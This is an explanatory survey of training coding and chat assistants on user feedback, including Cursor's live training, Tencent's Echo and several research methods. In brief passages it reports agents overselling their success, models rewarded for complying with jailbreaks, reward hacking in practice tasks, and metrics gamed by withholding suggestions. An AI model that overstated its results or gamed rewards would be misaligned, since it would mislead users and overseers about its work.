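Feedback is also common in general chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two collections. WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS came from a website where people compare models. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the model's answer, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. The LMSYS shares are probably too high, because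 those conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

Most of this feedback was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error, supplied a correction or asked for missing detail, and rarely praised an answer. Liu and colleagues checked whether refusals caused the negative feedback. The models refused in fewer than 3% of cases, whether or not the user then objected, so users were mostly reacting to unsatisfactory answers.

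Praise is hard to interpret. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, which suggests that users were pleased with good answers to clear questions. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were the worst written, and many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Praise can therefore follow either a good answer or a safety failure, and a program cannot distinguish the two from the praise alone.

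### Noisy reactions and missing ratings

Noise is the most obvious reason for a company not to use its records. Before a program can learn from a message, it has to recognise that the message contains feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to identify such messages. In full conversations it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Their attempts to train on such feedback had mixed results.

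Newer models do better. Baumann and colleagues used a model with 9 billion weights to label the pushback in their dataset. When it only had to decide whether a message was pushback, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4 agreed 83% of the time but was too expensive, because the model has to read the whole session up to each message it labels. Two people working separately agreed 94% of the time, so most of the remaining error comes from the models rather than from ambiguity.

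If such errors are random and equally common in both directions, training on labels with 79% accuracy takes about three times as much data as training on perfect ones. That is a good reason for a small company not to train on its users' messages, but a weak one for a company with millions of sessions, which has enough data to compensate.

More data does not remove systematic errors, such as users keeping insecure code because they never notice the flaw. Users may well also reward an agent that oversells its success if they believe the claim. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their dataset by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions.

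With explicit ratings, a program would not have to interpret users' messages. But asking for ratings interrupts people, and many do not answer, as Microsoft found when it surveyed its Copilot testers. Still, the shortage of ratings does little to explain why most usage records go unused, since about half of the turns in recorded coding sessions already contain a reaction from the user.

### Consent and contracts

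A company also needs permission to train on these records. A session transcript can contain private code, names, passwords and access keys, and a model trained on it might later reproduce them. Baumann and colleagues used one program to remove personal details from their public dataset and another to remove credentials.

The rules differ between individuals and organisations:

| Product | May train on interaction data | May not |
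|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, from 24 April 2026 | Free, Pro and Pro+ users who have not opted out | Business and Enterprise plans, and repositories that an enterprise owns |
| Cursor | Users who have turned Privacy Mode off | Users with Privacy Mode on |

If users had already opted out of data collection for product improvement, GitHub kept them opted out. It does not train on code that is only stored in private repositories, which it calls code "at rest". But if someone on an individual plan uses Copilot in a private repository, the code Copilot processes can become training data unless that person has opted out.

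Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lets the company train on prompts, code and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the mode is on by default for teams, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off. The tracking site ConductAtlas recorded the same basic rule in Cursor's terms on 9 September 2026.

These terms exclude much professional work, but they don't leave either company short of data. If GitHub could train on only 1% of the requests for Copilot's inline suggestions, it would still have about 610 million every 90 days. The larger problem is that the reactions come mostly from people on individual plans, while the resulting model may also serve companies with stricter coding rules and older, larger projects. If those companies' developers prefer small, cautious edits, a model trained on everyone else's reactions can't learn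 that preference.

### Who sees the reactions and who owns the weights

Many coding products let the user choose a model that another company owns. The company that makes the editor sees which edits the user deletes, but only the model's owner can change its weights, and the owner may never learn about the deletions. GitHub does not share its training data with outside model providers. If a user with Privacy Mode off selects a provider's model, Cursor may share prompts and "limited telemetry" with that provider, except for accounts created before 15 October 2025.

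A provider that receives the prompts can still learn from follow-up messages. It is much less likely to know what happened to the code a day later, because the developer edits and commits it outside the conversation. Baumann and colleagues therefore had to combine session transcripts with each project's version history to measure code survival.

The split is easier to overcome now that some good models have public weights. Cursor built Composer 2 on one of them, Kimi K2.5, and could then train it on reactions from its own editor. Anthropic doesn't face the split, because it makes both Claude Code and the model behind it. The split therefore explains why many reactions go to a company that cannot use them, but not why a company that controls both the product and the weights would rely mainly on other data.

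### The cost of waiting for users

Live training requires a company to repeatedly replace a very large model on its servers, a problem engineers have largely solved. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, but a single update changes it so little that Cursor can send only the differences. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that these compress to a few gigabytes. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Cursor's infrastructure, said the pause to swap in the new weights lasts about 30 seconds. Cursor uses the same system for simulated and live training.

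Waiting for the users takes far longer. In simulated training, some machines keep producing new attempts while others update the model. This makes the data slightly stale but wastes little computing power. Cursor's live training is on-policy, so many of the processors sit idle while reactions come in, as Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in the interview. A simulated training step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 of them fit in one five-hour live cycle. Cursor partly compensates by making each live update very large.

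Unlike simulation, live training can also give users a worse model. A company can limit the damage by trying a new version on a few users. One per cent of the requests to Cursor Tab would still be 4 million a day. An agent handles far fewer tasks, so the same precaution leaves much less data to learn from.

The risk also determines when live training can begin. Cassano points out that people will not use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches its agent to reason and use tools in simulation, and trains it on live use only once the model is good. Dzhulgakov calls live training "the cherry on top". On this account, live training comes last and could not replace simulation even with perfect rewards.

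### Practice tasks and repeated attempts

A practice task has tests to check the result, and the model can attempt it many times. Dzhulgakov gives 16 and 128 as typical numbers of attempts, while a live user sees only one.

Repeated attempts at a task help separate the quality of the work from the difficulty of the task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A success is scored 1 and a failure 0, so the rewards have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With one attempt per task, every success on an easy task looks like excellent work, although the model nearly always succeeds there. With enough attempts at each task, the program can compare each reward with that task's own average, and the variance falls to 0.09. In this example, differences in task difficulty caused 64% of the original variance.

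In Cursor's practice sessions, the model works in a copy of the Cursor environment with the same tools, and each session runs on its own virtual computer. The mix of tasks follows the most common ways people use the product, so usage records can influence training even when no user's reaction enters the reward. Cursor also tests the model on CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' sessions. The requests in CursorBench are short, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined.

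Tests can show whether code works, but not whether the agent was pleasant to work with. Cursor had to add separate rewards for coding style and communication, as well as penalties for faults such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. It also had to express a user's impatience as a formula. The penalty for effort is

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where x combines the length of the model's output, the number of tool calls and similar costs, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first three units of effort cost 2 points. Three more units after the first 99 cost only 0.3. The model therefore learns to be quick with simple requests and still has room to work on hard ones, much as a developer will wait longer for a large change than for a renamed variable.

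The formula is the engineers' guess at what users want, and such guesses are incomplete. During training, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor watched for such behaviors and added rewards to correct them. Real users might have complained about the comments, but the simulated training had none.

Companies accept these gaps because training still improves their models. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Part of the gain came from further training on code before reinforcement learning started, and Cursor does not report the two contributions separately.

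Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, provides a cleaner case. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes training that started from Kimi K2.7, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition's further training raised the model's score on the company's FrontierCode benchmark from 30.1% to 42.3%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in the command line, from 72.7% to 81.5%. The team ran automated tests on every practice task, removed tasks that taught the model little, and altered others to make reward hacking harder. The paper highlights four parts of the method, and none of them depends on live users.

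These gains cannot be compared directly with the fall of about 3% in dissatisfied messages that Cursor reported from live training, because a benchmark score and a complaint rate measure different things. But for a company deciding where to spend its next month of computing time, practice tasks offer a large, quick and repeatable gain, while live training offers a smaller one that is slower to measure and harder to verify. This is probably the strongest explanation for why companies that own both the product and the weights leave the records unused.

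### Simulated users

Researchers have tried using a language model to simulate the missing user. Whether this works depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant in internal use. It classified whether developers described a problem clearly or vaguely and what they thought had caused it (no opinion, the right cause, something irrelevant, or the wrong cause). Most benchmarks with simulated users assume a developer who describes the problem clearly and is right about the cause. Only 19% of the sessions that changed code began that way, and only 0.72% continued that way for five turns on the same problem.

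Wu and colleagues then built a realistic simulated user whose style changes from turn to turn at the rates they had measured. They tested four agents on 50 tasks with this user and with the ideal one. Three agents did better with the ideal user, while the fourth, Kimi K3, did slightly better with the realistic one. GPT-6 Astra's score, which rewards solving a task in fewer turns, was 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the realistic one.

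Conversation also changed the ranking of the agents. In the full set of 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 23 in the first turn and GPT-6 Astra solved only 9. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had solved 59 and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 55. The final gap of four tasks is too small to mean much, but Claude Fable 5.1 had clearly lost its early lead. Training that rewards only the first answer could therefore favour a different agent from the one that works best over a whole conversation.

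Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used simulated users for training because they consider real logs scarce, costly and hard to turn into examples that a program can check. A real request rarely comes with tests that define success, so they started from coding tasks that already had tests and added a conversation. Their simulated user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them and reports failures. To make it realistic, they adjusted its instructions until its next message resembled what the real user in SWE-chat had written at the same point. They also gave it a range of personalities based on real users' histories. The model's final answer still has to pass the original tests.

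They trained two models this way and tested them on SWE-Together, a set of 109 tasks that other researchers reconstructed from real sessions. The model with 4 billion weights improved from 6.0% to 20.6%. Ordinary training on the same tasks without conversations brought it to 17.0%. The model with 27 billion weights improved from 34.9% to 38.5%, while ordinary training lowered its score to 27.1%.

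Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The small model averaged 34.0 across three benchmarks with the full method, 32.0 without the user behaviour learned from real histories, 28.2 without the conversations, and 25.0 without running the tests while preparing the data. The information from real users was therefore the least important of the three, at least for passing tests.

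Users care about more than whether the code passes tests. After the training, the simulated users in SWE-Together had to correct both models more. The measure of their effort rose from 2.91 to 3.44 for the large model and from 3.78 to 6.58 for the small one. This may be partly because a more capable model stays in the conversation long enough to receive more corrections. But the reward counted only the tests that the final answer passed, so the training did not reward the model for saving the user trouble.

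Such gains may not carry over fully to real people. The simulated users in training and those in SWE-Together both derive from SWE-chat, so a model could improve by adapting to that group of volunteers. The simulated user in training also sees the reference solution, so it is much less likely than a real developer to accept broken code or insist on the wrong cause of a problem. Li and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models playing users tend to be unusually cooperative and well organised, and that models that are stronger assistants can be less realistic as users.

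Even a simulator that perfectly imitated the users in a log would cover only situations like those in the log, where people were responding to the agents of early and mid-2026. If training produces a new habit, such as Composer's needless questions, the simulator's responses would be guesses at how people would react, whereas live users would provide real reactions.

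## Training on users' corrections and follow-up messages

An accept or a rejection reveals little about what the developer wanted, but developers also correct suggestions and send follow-up messages, which can reveal more. Suppose an assistant suggests `timeout=30` and the developer changes it to `timeout=60`. A log of accepts and rejections would record only whether the developer took the suggestion, while the edit also shows which part was wrong and what should replace it.

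A developer's correction can carry more information than an acceptance or rejection. The difference can be estimated roughly in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If developers accept 25% of suggestions, each reaction carries 0.81 bits on average. If the model had given the corrected line a probability of 1%, seeing the developer write it provides log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Training on a correction can raise the probability of the right line directly, while training on a rejection can only make the rejected line less likely.

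In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat one edit as three kinds of training data. It is preference data, because the developer presumably prefers the edited version to the original. The edited version is also an example to imitate, and the amount of editing is a quantity to reduce. Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice among the three depends on the user, the data and the model. In tests on two kinds of task, a combination did better than any one of the three alone.

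Written complaints also contain more information than a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example "Good start, but the code can be more efficient". Converting this to a score of 0.6 out of 1 would lose the part about efficiency. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, by its measure of difficulty, learning from a message that reveals the reward is never harder than learning from the reward itself, but many real messages don't reveal the reward so clearly.

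A correction may also contain something the model could not have known. If a user asks for a database script and then writes "use PostgreSQL", the model may have overlooked a clue, or the user may have forgotten to mention the requirement. If training treats every such message as correcting a mistake, the model will learn to assume PostgreSQL for people who never asked for it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related risk that models trained on written critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too.

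### Learning from the code developers leave in place

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the completion model in Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy on what developers ended up writing. Over 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud use the assistant each day, sending an average of 273 completion requests each.

Suppose a developer's cursor is between the lines `subtotal = sum(prices)` and `return total`. The assistant suggests `total = subtotal * 1.2`. The developer ignores it and writes `total = subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)`, then adds one line to round the result and another to log it. Echo uses the code before and after the cursor at the time of the request as two anchors. It treats the task as unfinished while both anchors remain in the file and the cursor stays between them. When the developer starts editing another file, or changes or deletes an anchor, Echo takes the code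 between the anchors as the answer.

In this example, that code is three lines long, more than the developer needed from one suggestion. A language model, which Dong and colleagues call the teacher, therefore cuts the code down to the next logical unit, short enough for a developer to check in seconds. Here it would keep the line with `tax_rate`. The teacher's instructions are to shorten and tidy the code without changing its logic.

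Another language model then checks each example. It removes code with syntax errors, inconsistent variables, passwords, personal details or malicious patterns. It also judges from the context whether any code was needed, and the pipeline discards the example if that judgement conflicts with what the developer did. This removes accidents, but also cases where the developer had information that the checking model lacked. The engineers also reduce the share of edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, because many of these are large blocks of pasted code.

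Some examples have an empty answer, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, the best ratio was one empty example to ten non-empty ones, or about 4,500 empty examples. With a higher share, the model became too reluctant to make suggestions. Dong and colleagues found that larger datasets needed an even smaller share of empty examples, because models easily learn to suggest nothing. They also used more medium-length examples and fewer that were very short, such as closing brackets.

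The training itself is ordinary imitation. For each example, the program reduces

loss = −log π(c | prefix, suffix)

where c is the shortened code and the prefix and suffix are the code around the cursor. If the model gives c a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.69.

This formula contains no reward, so the model has none to exploit during training. Using the developer's code as the target, rather than the model's output, also eases two difficulties of policy gradient training. Examples remain usable after the model changes, and Echo can learn from code that a developer wrote entirely by hand, which reduces the gap in the data left by hidden suggestions.

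The formula also omits the model's original suggestion. Dong and colleagues attribute much of Echo's value to the difference between the flawed suggestion and the final code, but the model is trained only on unfinished files and what Tencent's developers wrote next. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on recent company code, whether or not it includes corrections. The team could have tested this by training another model on 50,000 similar gaps cut from Tencent's finished code, but it reports no such comparison.

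### How much Echo improved completions

Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7% (a relative increase of 39%), while the share of code written by AI rose only from 35.2% to 38.3% (a relative increase of 9%).

The AI-written share would have reached about 49% if the model had made as many suggestions as before and the accepted ones had been as long. So the model must have made fewer suggestions, or developers must have accepted shorter ones. If both measures count the same accepted code, the number of suggestions multiplied by the length of the accepted ones fell by about 22% per line of finished code. Echo's pipeline could cause either change, since the teacher shortens the answers and the empty examples train the model to suggest nothing. As with Cursor Tab, developers probably gained more from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions than from getting more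 AI-written code.

The team also deployed the model to users outside the company. Their acceptance rate rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, and the AI-written share from 36.05% to 40.58%. The gap between the two increases was largest for C and C++, where acceptance rose from 25.30% to 39.35% but the AI-written share rose only from 47.67% to 49.03%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this the training caused. Over five months, developers may have learned when to trust the assistant, or engineers may have changed when or how the editor displayed suggestions, which can itself affect acceptance. Dong and colleagues used A/B tests to choose the mix of training examples but do not report a randomised comparison of the old and new models. Among outside users, acceptance rose by 9.7 to 17 percentage points in every language group, so a change in the mix of languages cannot explain the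 increase.

A model can raise its acceptance rate without being more useful, by suggesting fragments or withholding suggestions. Dong and colleagues are therefore wrong to call acceptance rate "un-gamifiable", a term they also apply to the AI-written share. Echo avoids the worst of this problem because its training did not reward acceptance directly. But the engineers adjusted the pipeline using production measures, so their choices could favour suggestions that are easy to accept. The AI-written share is harder to raise by withholding suggestions, though padded code could still inflate it.

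Echo also treats a developer's final code as correct, but moving to another file shows only that the developer has stopped editing for now. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround. As the model improves, training on these workarounds could teach it to write worse code than it would have written without them.

In a separate test on Python, the team increased the number of training examples from 30,000 to 200,000, and the model's output generally became more similar to the reference code. The team measured similarity with BLEU, which counts overlapping sequences of words but does not show whether the code works or whether developers find it useful.

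### Scoring each token with the user's next message

A user who complains in words usually does not supply a replacement answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead use the model's own ability to interpret the complaint. The program runs the same model over its original answer twice, once as before and once with the user's next message added to the input. It then gives each token of the answer a score:

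Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

- x is the conversation up to and including the user's request.
- yᵢ is the token at position i in the model's answer.
- o is the user's next message.
- Aᵢ is the score that takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient update.

Training encourages tokens that the user's message makes more likely and discourages tokens that the message makes less likely, which receive a negative score.

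In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been only YES or NO. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 90% to 95%, for a score of log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. The comma's probability falls from 60% to 2%, for a score of about −3.4. The probability of the next word, "water", might fall only from 70% to 50%, for a score of about −0.34, because a model that has already written the comma is likely to continue the sentence. The comma, where the answer went wrong, therefore gets the strongest penalty, and the correct "YES" gets a slight boost. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would have discouraged "YES" as well.

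The comparison is the same as in Composer 2.5's textual feedback, except that the user's message is the hint, so nobody has to write a separate one. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student. They prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, raising these scores is equivalent to raising the user's unstated reward.

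Irrelevant follow-up messages have little effect on the scores. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the scores for the email were close to zero. When a user asked for a more formal draft, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative scores. But the method does not distinguish mistakes from preferences that the model could not have inferred from the request. If a developer writes "actually, use tabs", the method would penalize the spaces in the previous answer as if they were mistakes. Over many users, opposite preferences may cancel out, but a requirement that people often forget to mention would push the model consistently in one direction.

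Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildFeedback, a collection of chats selected from WildChat because they seemed to contain feedback. They used 14,000 conversations, with about 50,000 answers that were followed by another user message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy for the models being trained. The researchers did not correct for this because the necessary probabilities were unavailable.

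| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unselected chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

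Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The smallest model got worse at maths and coding, and so did Qwen3-8B when it trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations. The method relies on the model to interpret complaints correctly, which may explain why the larger Qwen model improved more evenly.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT-4's answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The gains therefore depended on the users' messages and did not come from copying GPT-4.

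In a further test of personalisation, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, and the simulated user's preferences were much more consistent than those of most real people.

### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Another approach is to have a model write the answer the user seemed to want. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of what they call reinforcement learning from human interaction, both on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

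In the version with user-guided rewrites, a classifier first finds messages in which a user tries again with some feedback. The model then revises its earlier answer in light of that feedback. This produces a pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises log σ(m), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and

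m = β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original answer, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how strongly the pair affects training. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so m is 0 and σ(m) is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, m rises to log 4 and σ(m) to 0.8.

The version with user-based rewards handles requests that received no feedback. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, which might include a preference for numbers and concrete evidence. The model in training writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using that description. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair. The rewards come from a model's estimate of what the user would like rather than from a reaction to any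 of the 64 answers.

The main test used conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer, taking the user's history into account. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on user-guided rewrites and 51.3% after training with user-based rewards.

Users' feedback caused only part of this 19.5-point gain. In a control experiment, the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint or its first attempt, and training still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so feedback added 5.7 points. A reward model that ignored the user's history brought the rate to 47.9%, so the personal descriptions added 3.4 points. On AlpacaEval, which has no user history, rewrites scored 35.2% with the feedback and 34.7% without it.

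Quality filtering mattered more than the feedback. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original answer, then applied a second filter for overall quality. In their ablation, the gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with both filters and 2.5 points without them. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the reward model, which already encoded a standard for good answers.

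To avoid training on OpenAI's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so some messages no longer matched the answers before them. For example, a user might complain about a missing label on a chart that Llama had labelled correctly. A company with its own complete logs would not have this noise, so its results could be better.

Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama, judging 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites in 72.6% of cases and the one trained with user-based rewards in 74.0%. This confirms that the models improved, but it does not show how much the users' feedback helped, because the participants did not compare the trained models with the controls.

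For tasks with a right answer, the researchers simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. A developer who reports that a particular function fails gives similar information. But the simulated complaints were based on human labels of the faulty steps, whereas a developer may blame the wrong function.

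### Help on short questions, harm on long ones

Liu and colleagues also had a model rewrite answers that drew complaints, but found that the rewrites could do harm. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original chats, wrote the new answers. Two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, then learned to imitate them. Each training set contained 20,000 conversations. The results for WildChat were:

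| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Training on rewrites that used the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it gave worse results than training on new answers written without the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The LMSYS chats gave similar results on WildBench, but on MT-Bench, using the complaint helped Vicuna and made almost no difference to Mistral.

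Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Their comparison of the rewritten answers supports this. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored a rewrite that used the user's complaint higher than a fresh answer in 19% of LMSYS cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The rewrites had apparently added things that made sense only after the complaint.

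The team also tried training only on whether feedback was positive or negative. They used KTO, a method that needs just a good or bad label for each answer, to encourage answers that drew praise and discourage those that drew complaints. On LMSYS data, this left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral's MT-Bench score improved, but much less than when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

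These findings partly agree with those of Jin and colleagues, since both teams found that feedback added little when the judge was given only the request. Jin and colleagues found a larger benefit when the judge was also given the user's history, and they filtered out bad rewrites, which Liu and colleagues did not. Jin and colleagues also found DPO more effective than imitation, probably because it shows the model what to avoid as well as what to write. The result on user history suggests that a coding assistant might get more from complaints by learning the habits of a particular developer or project than by applying each complaint to everyone.

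### When silence is not rejection

Most answers draw neither an edit nor a complaint. RLinf's version of Cursor's loop counted such silence as a rejection. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show how to avoid this. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if two things are true:

copy = liked × acted

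Each term is 0 or 1. Depending on the task, a user may like an answer but have no reason to copy it. People often copy useful facts, for example, but rarely copy part of a casual conversation.

If p is the probability that the user likes an answer and q is the probability that the user would act on a good one, the probability that an uncopied answer was still liked is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose a user likes 60% of answers, both to factual questions and in casual conversation, and copies only answers they like. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like, there is a 13% chance that they liked a factual answer they didn't copy. If they copy 30% of the conversational answers they like, the chance is 51%. A program that gave both uncopied answers a reward of 0 would be roughly right about the factual answer and badly wrong about the conversational one.

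ImplicitRM trains one predictor for p and another for q. It uses their current estimates to divide the uncopied answers into three groups: those the user liked but didn't copy, those disliked by a user who wouldn't have copied even a good answer, and those disliked by a user who would have copied a good answer. Copied answers form a fourth group. It then updates both predictors to fit these estimated groups and repeats the process. The predictor of p becomes the reward model.

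The log records only how often users copy, which equals p × q, so p and q are hard to separate. If users copy 18% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60% of those answers and copy 30% of the ones they like (p = 0.6, q = 0.3), or the other way round. In the first case, users liked 51% of the uncopied answers, and in the second only 15%. The method's formulas treat p and q symmetrically, so they do not determine which case is correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the reward model's training objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated groups are correct. A product team could help separate p from q by recording things that affect only q, such as whether the copy button was visible.

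The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets in which people or models had already rated the answers, and simulated which users would react. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. On UltraFeedback, the share rose from 15% when silence counted as rejection to 52% with ImplicitRM. On HelpSteer it rose from 12% to 31%, and on PKU-SafeRLHF from 55% to 79%. The advantage shrank as satisfied users reacted more often.

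ImplicitRM assumes that a positive reaction always means the user liked the answer, but programmers often press Tab to accept an inline suggestion and check the code afterwards. For inline suggestions, its model of user behaviour would need another term to account for code that users accept but turn out not to like. Wang, Yang and colleagues leave such mistaken reactions to future work.

Users who give no feedback may still reveal their preferences by how they read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 paid workers during 1,336 questions to language models. In 695 of these, the worker compared two answers side by side. A reward model given only the text predicted the worker's choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A predictor that also used mouse and gaze data was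 right 64% of the time.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. People have to scroll through long answers, so the pointer follows what they read, and they tend to spend more time on answers they like. The researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a form of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models on a ten-point scale, and their average score rose by 0.12 with text-only predictions, by 0.35 with mouse data but no gaze data, and by only 0.19 with both. The predictor that used both was slightly more accurate, but Chang and colleagues suspect that it had fitted noise in the gaze data.

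A code editor could record how a developer scrolls through an agent's changes in the same way. This would work poorly for inline suggestions, which are short enough to read without moving the mouse. Time spent reading is also ambiguous in code review, since a developer may spend longest on the part that looks wrong. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent.

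### Feedback the model did not expect

The model learns most from corrections it would not have predicted, but mistaken or irrelevant feedback is also hard to predict. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signal-or-noise dilemma. Echo mostly deals with it by removing hard-to-predict examples, including some of the most valuable ones.

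Their system, UNO, tries to use such feedback more cautiously. It first turns each complaint into short rules. If a user finds a news report about an academic paper too technical, for example, the rules might be to use plain language and explain the practical impact. The model revises its answer to follow the rules, and the system groups similar requests and rules. It then has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the complaint, and measures how far the predictions are from the actual rules.

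If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to answer that group of requests directly. It uses the adapter only if a language model judges the adapter's answers to be better than the original model's. If the gap is large or the adapter fails this check, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic learns to predict users' complaints, and the original model revises its draft using the critic's comments. Mistaken feedback can then lead to a bad comment, but it does not change the weights used to write the first draft. The extra steps make the average response take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

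The researchers tested two models, Qwen3-8B and phi-4, on four groups of tasks with simulated users. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten answers, using imitation or DPO, scored below the original model in 10 of 16 results. In the worst case, DPO lowered phi-4's score on tasks with long inputs and short outputs from 46.5 to 32.6, while UNO raised it to 52.6. UNO improved on the original model in all eight combinations of model and task group, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. It also did better than the alternatives on real conversations from WildChat, where a reward model judged the answers.

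### Live users and coding tasks

These methods differ in what they extract from each interaction and in how closely their tests resemble real use.

| Method | What one interaction provides | Main source of error | People involved in the test | Test on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Code to imitate | Workarounds and changes of plan | Live users, before and after | Yes, completions |
| Self-distillation | A score for every token | Requirements the user adds later | None; old chats | Part of one benchmark |
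| User-guided rewrites | A better answer paired with the original | Poor rewrites | Ten raters; old chats | No separate result |
| ImplicitRM | An estimate of whether the user liked the answer | Confusing liking with acting | None; simulated reactions | No |
| UNO | Rules for revising the answer | Mistaking noise for new knowledge | None; simulated users and old chats | No separate result |
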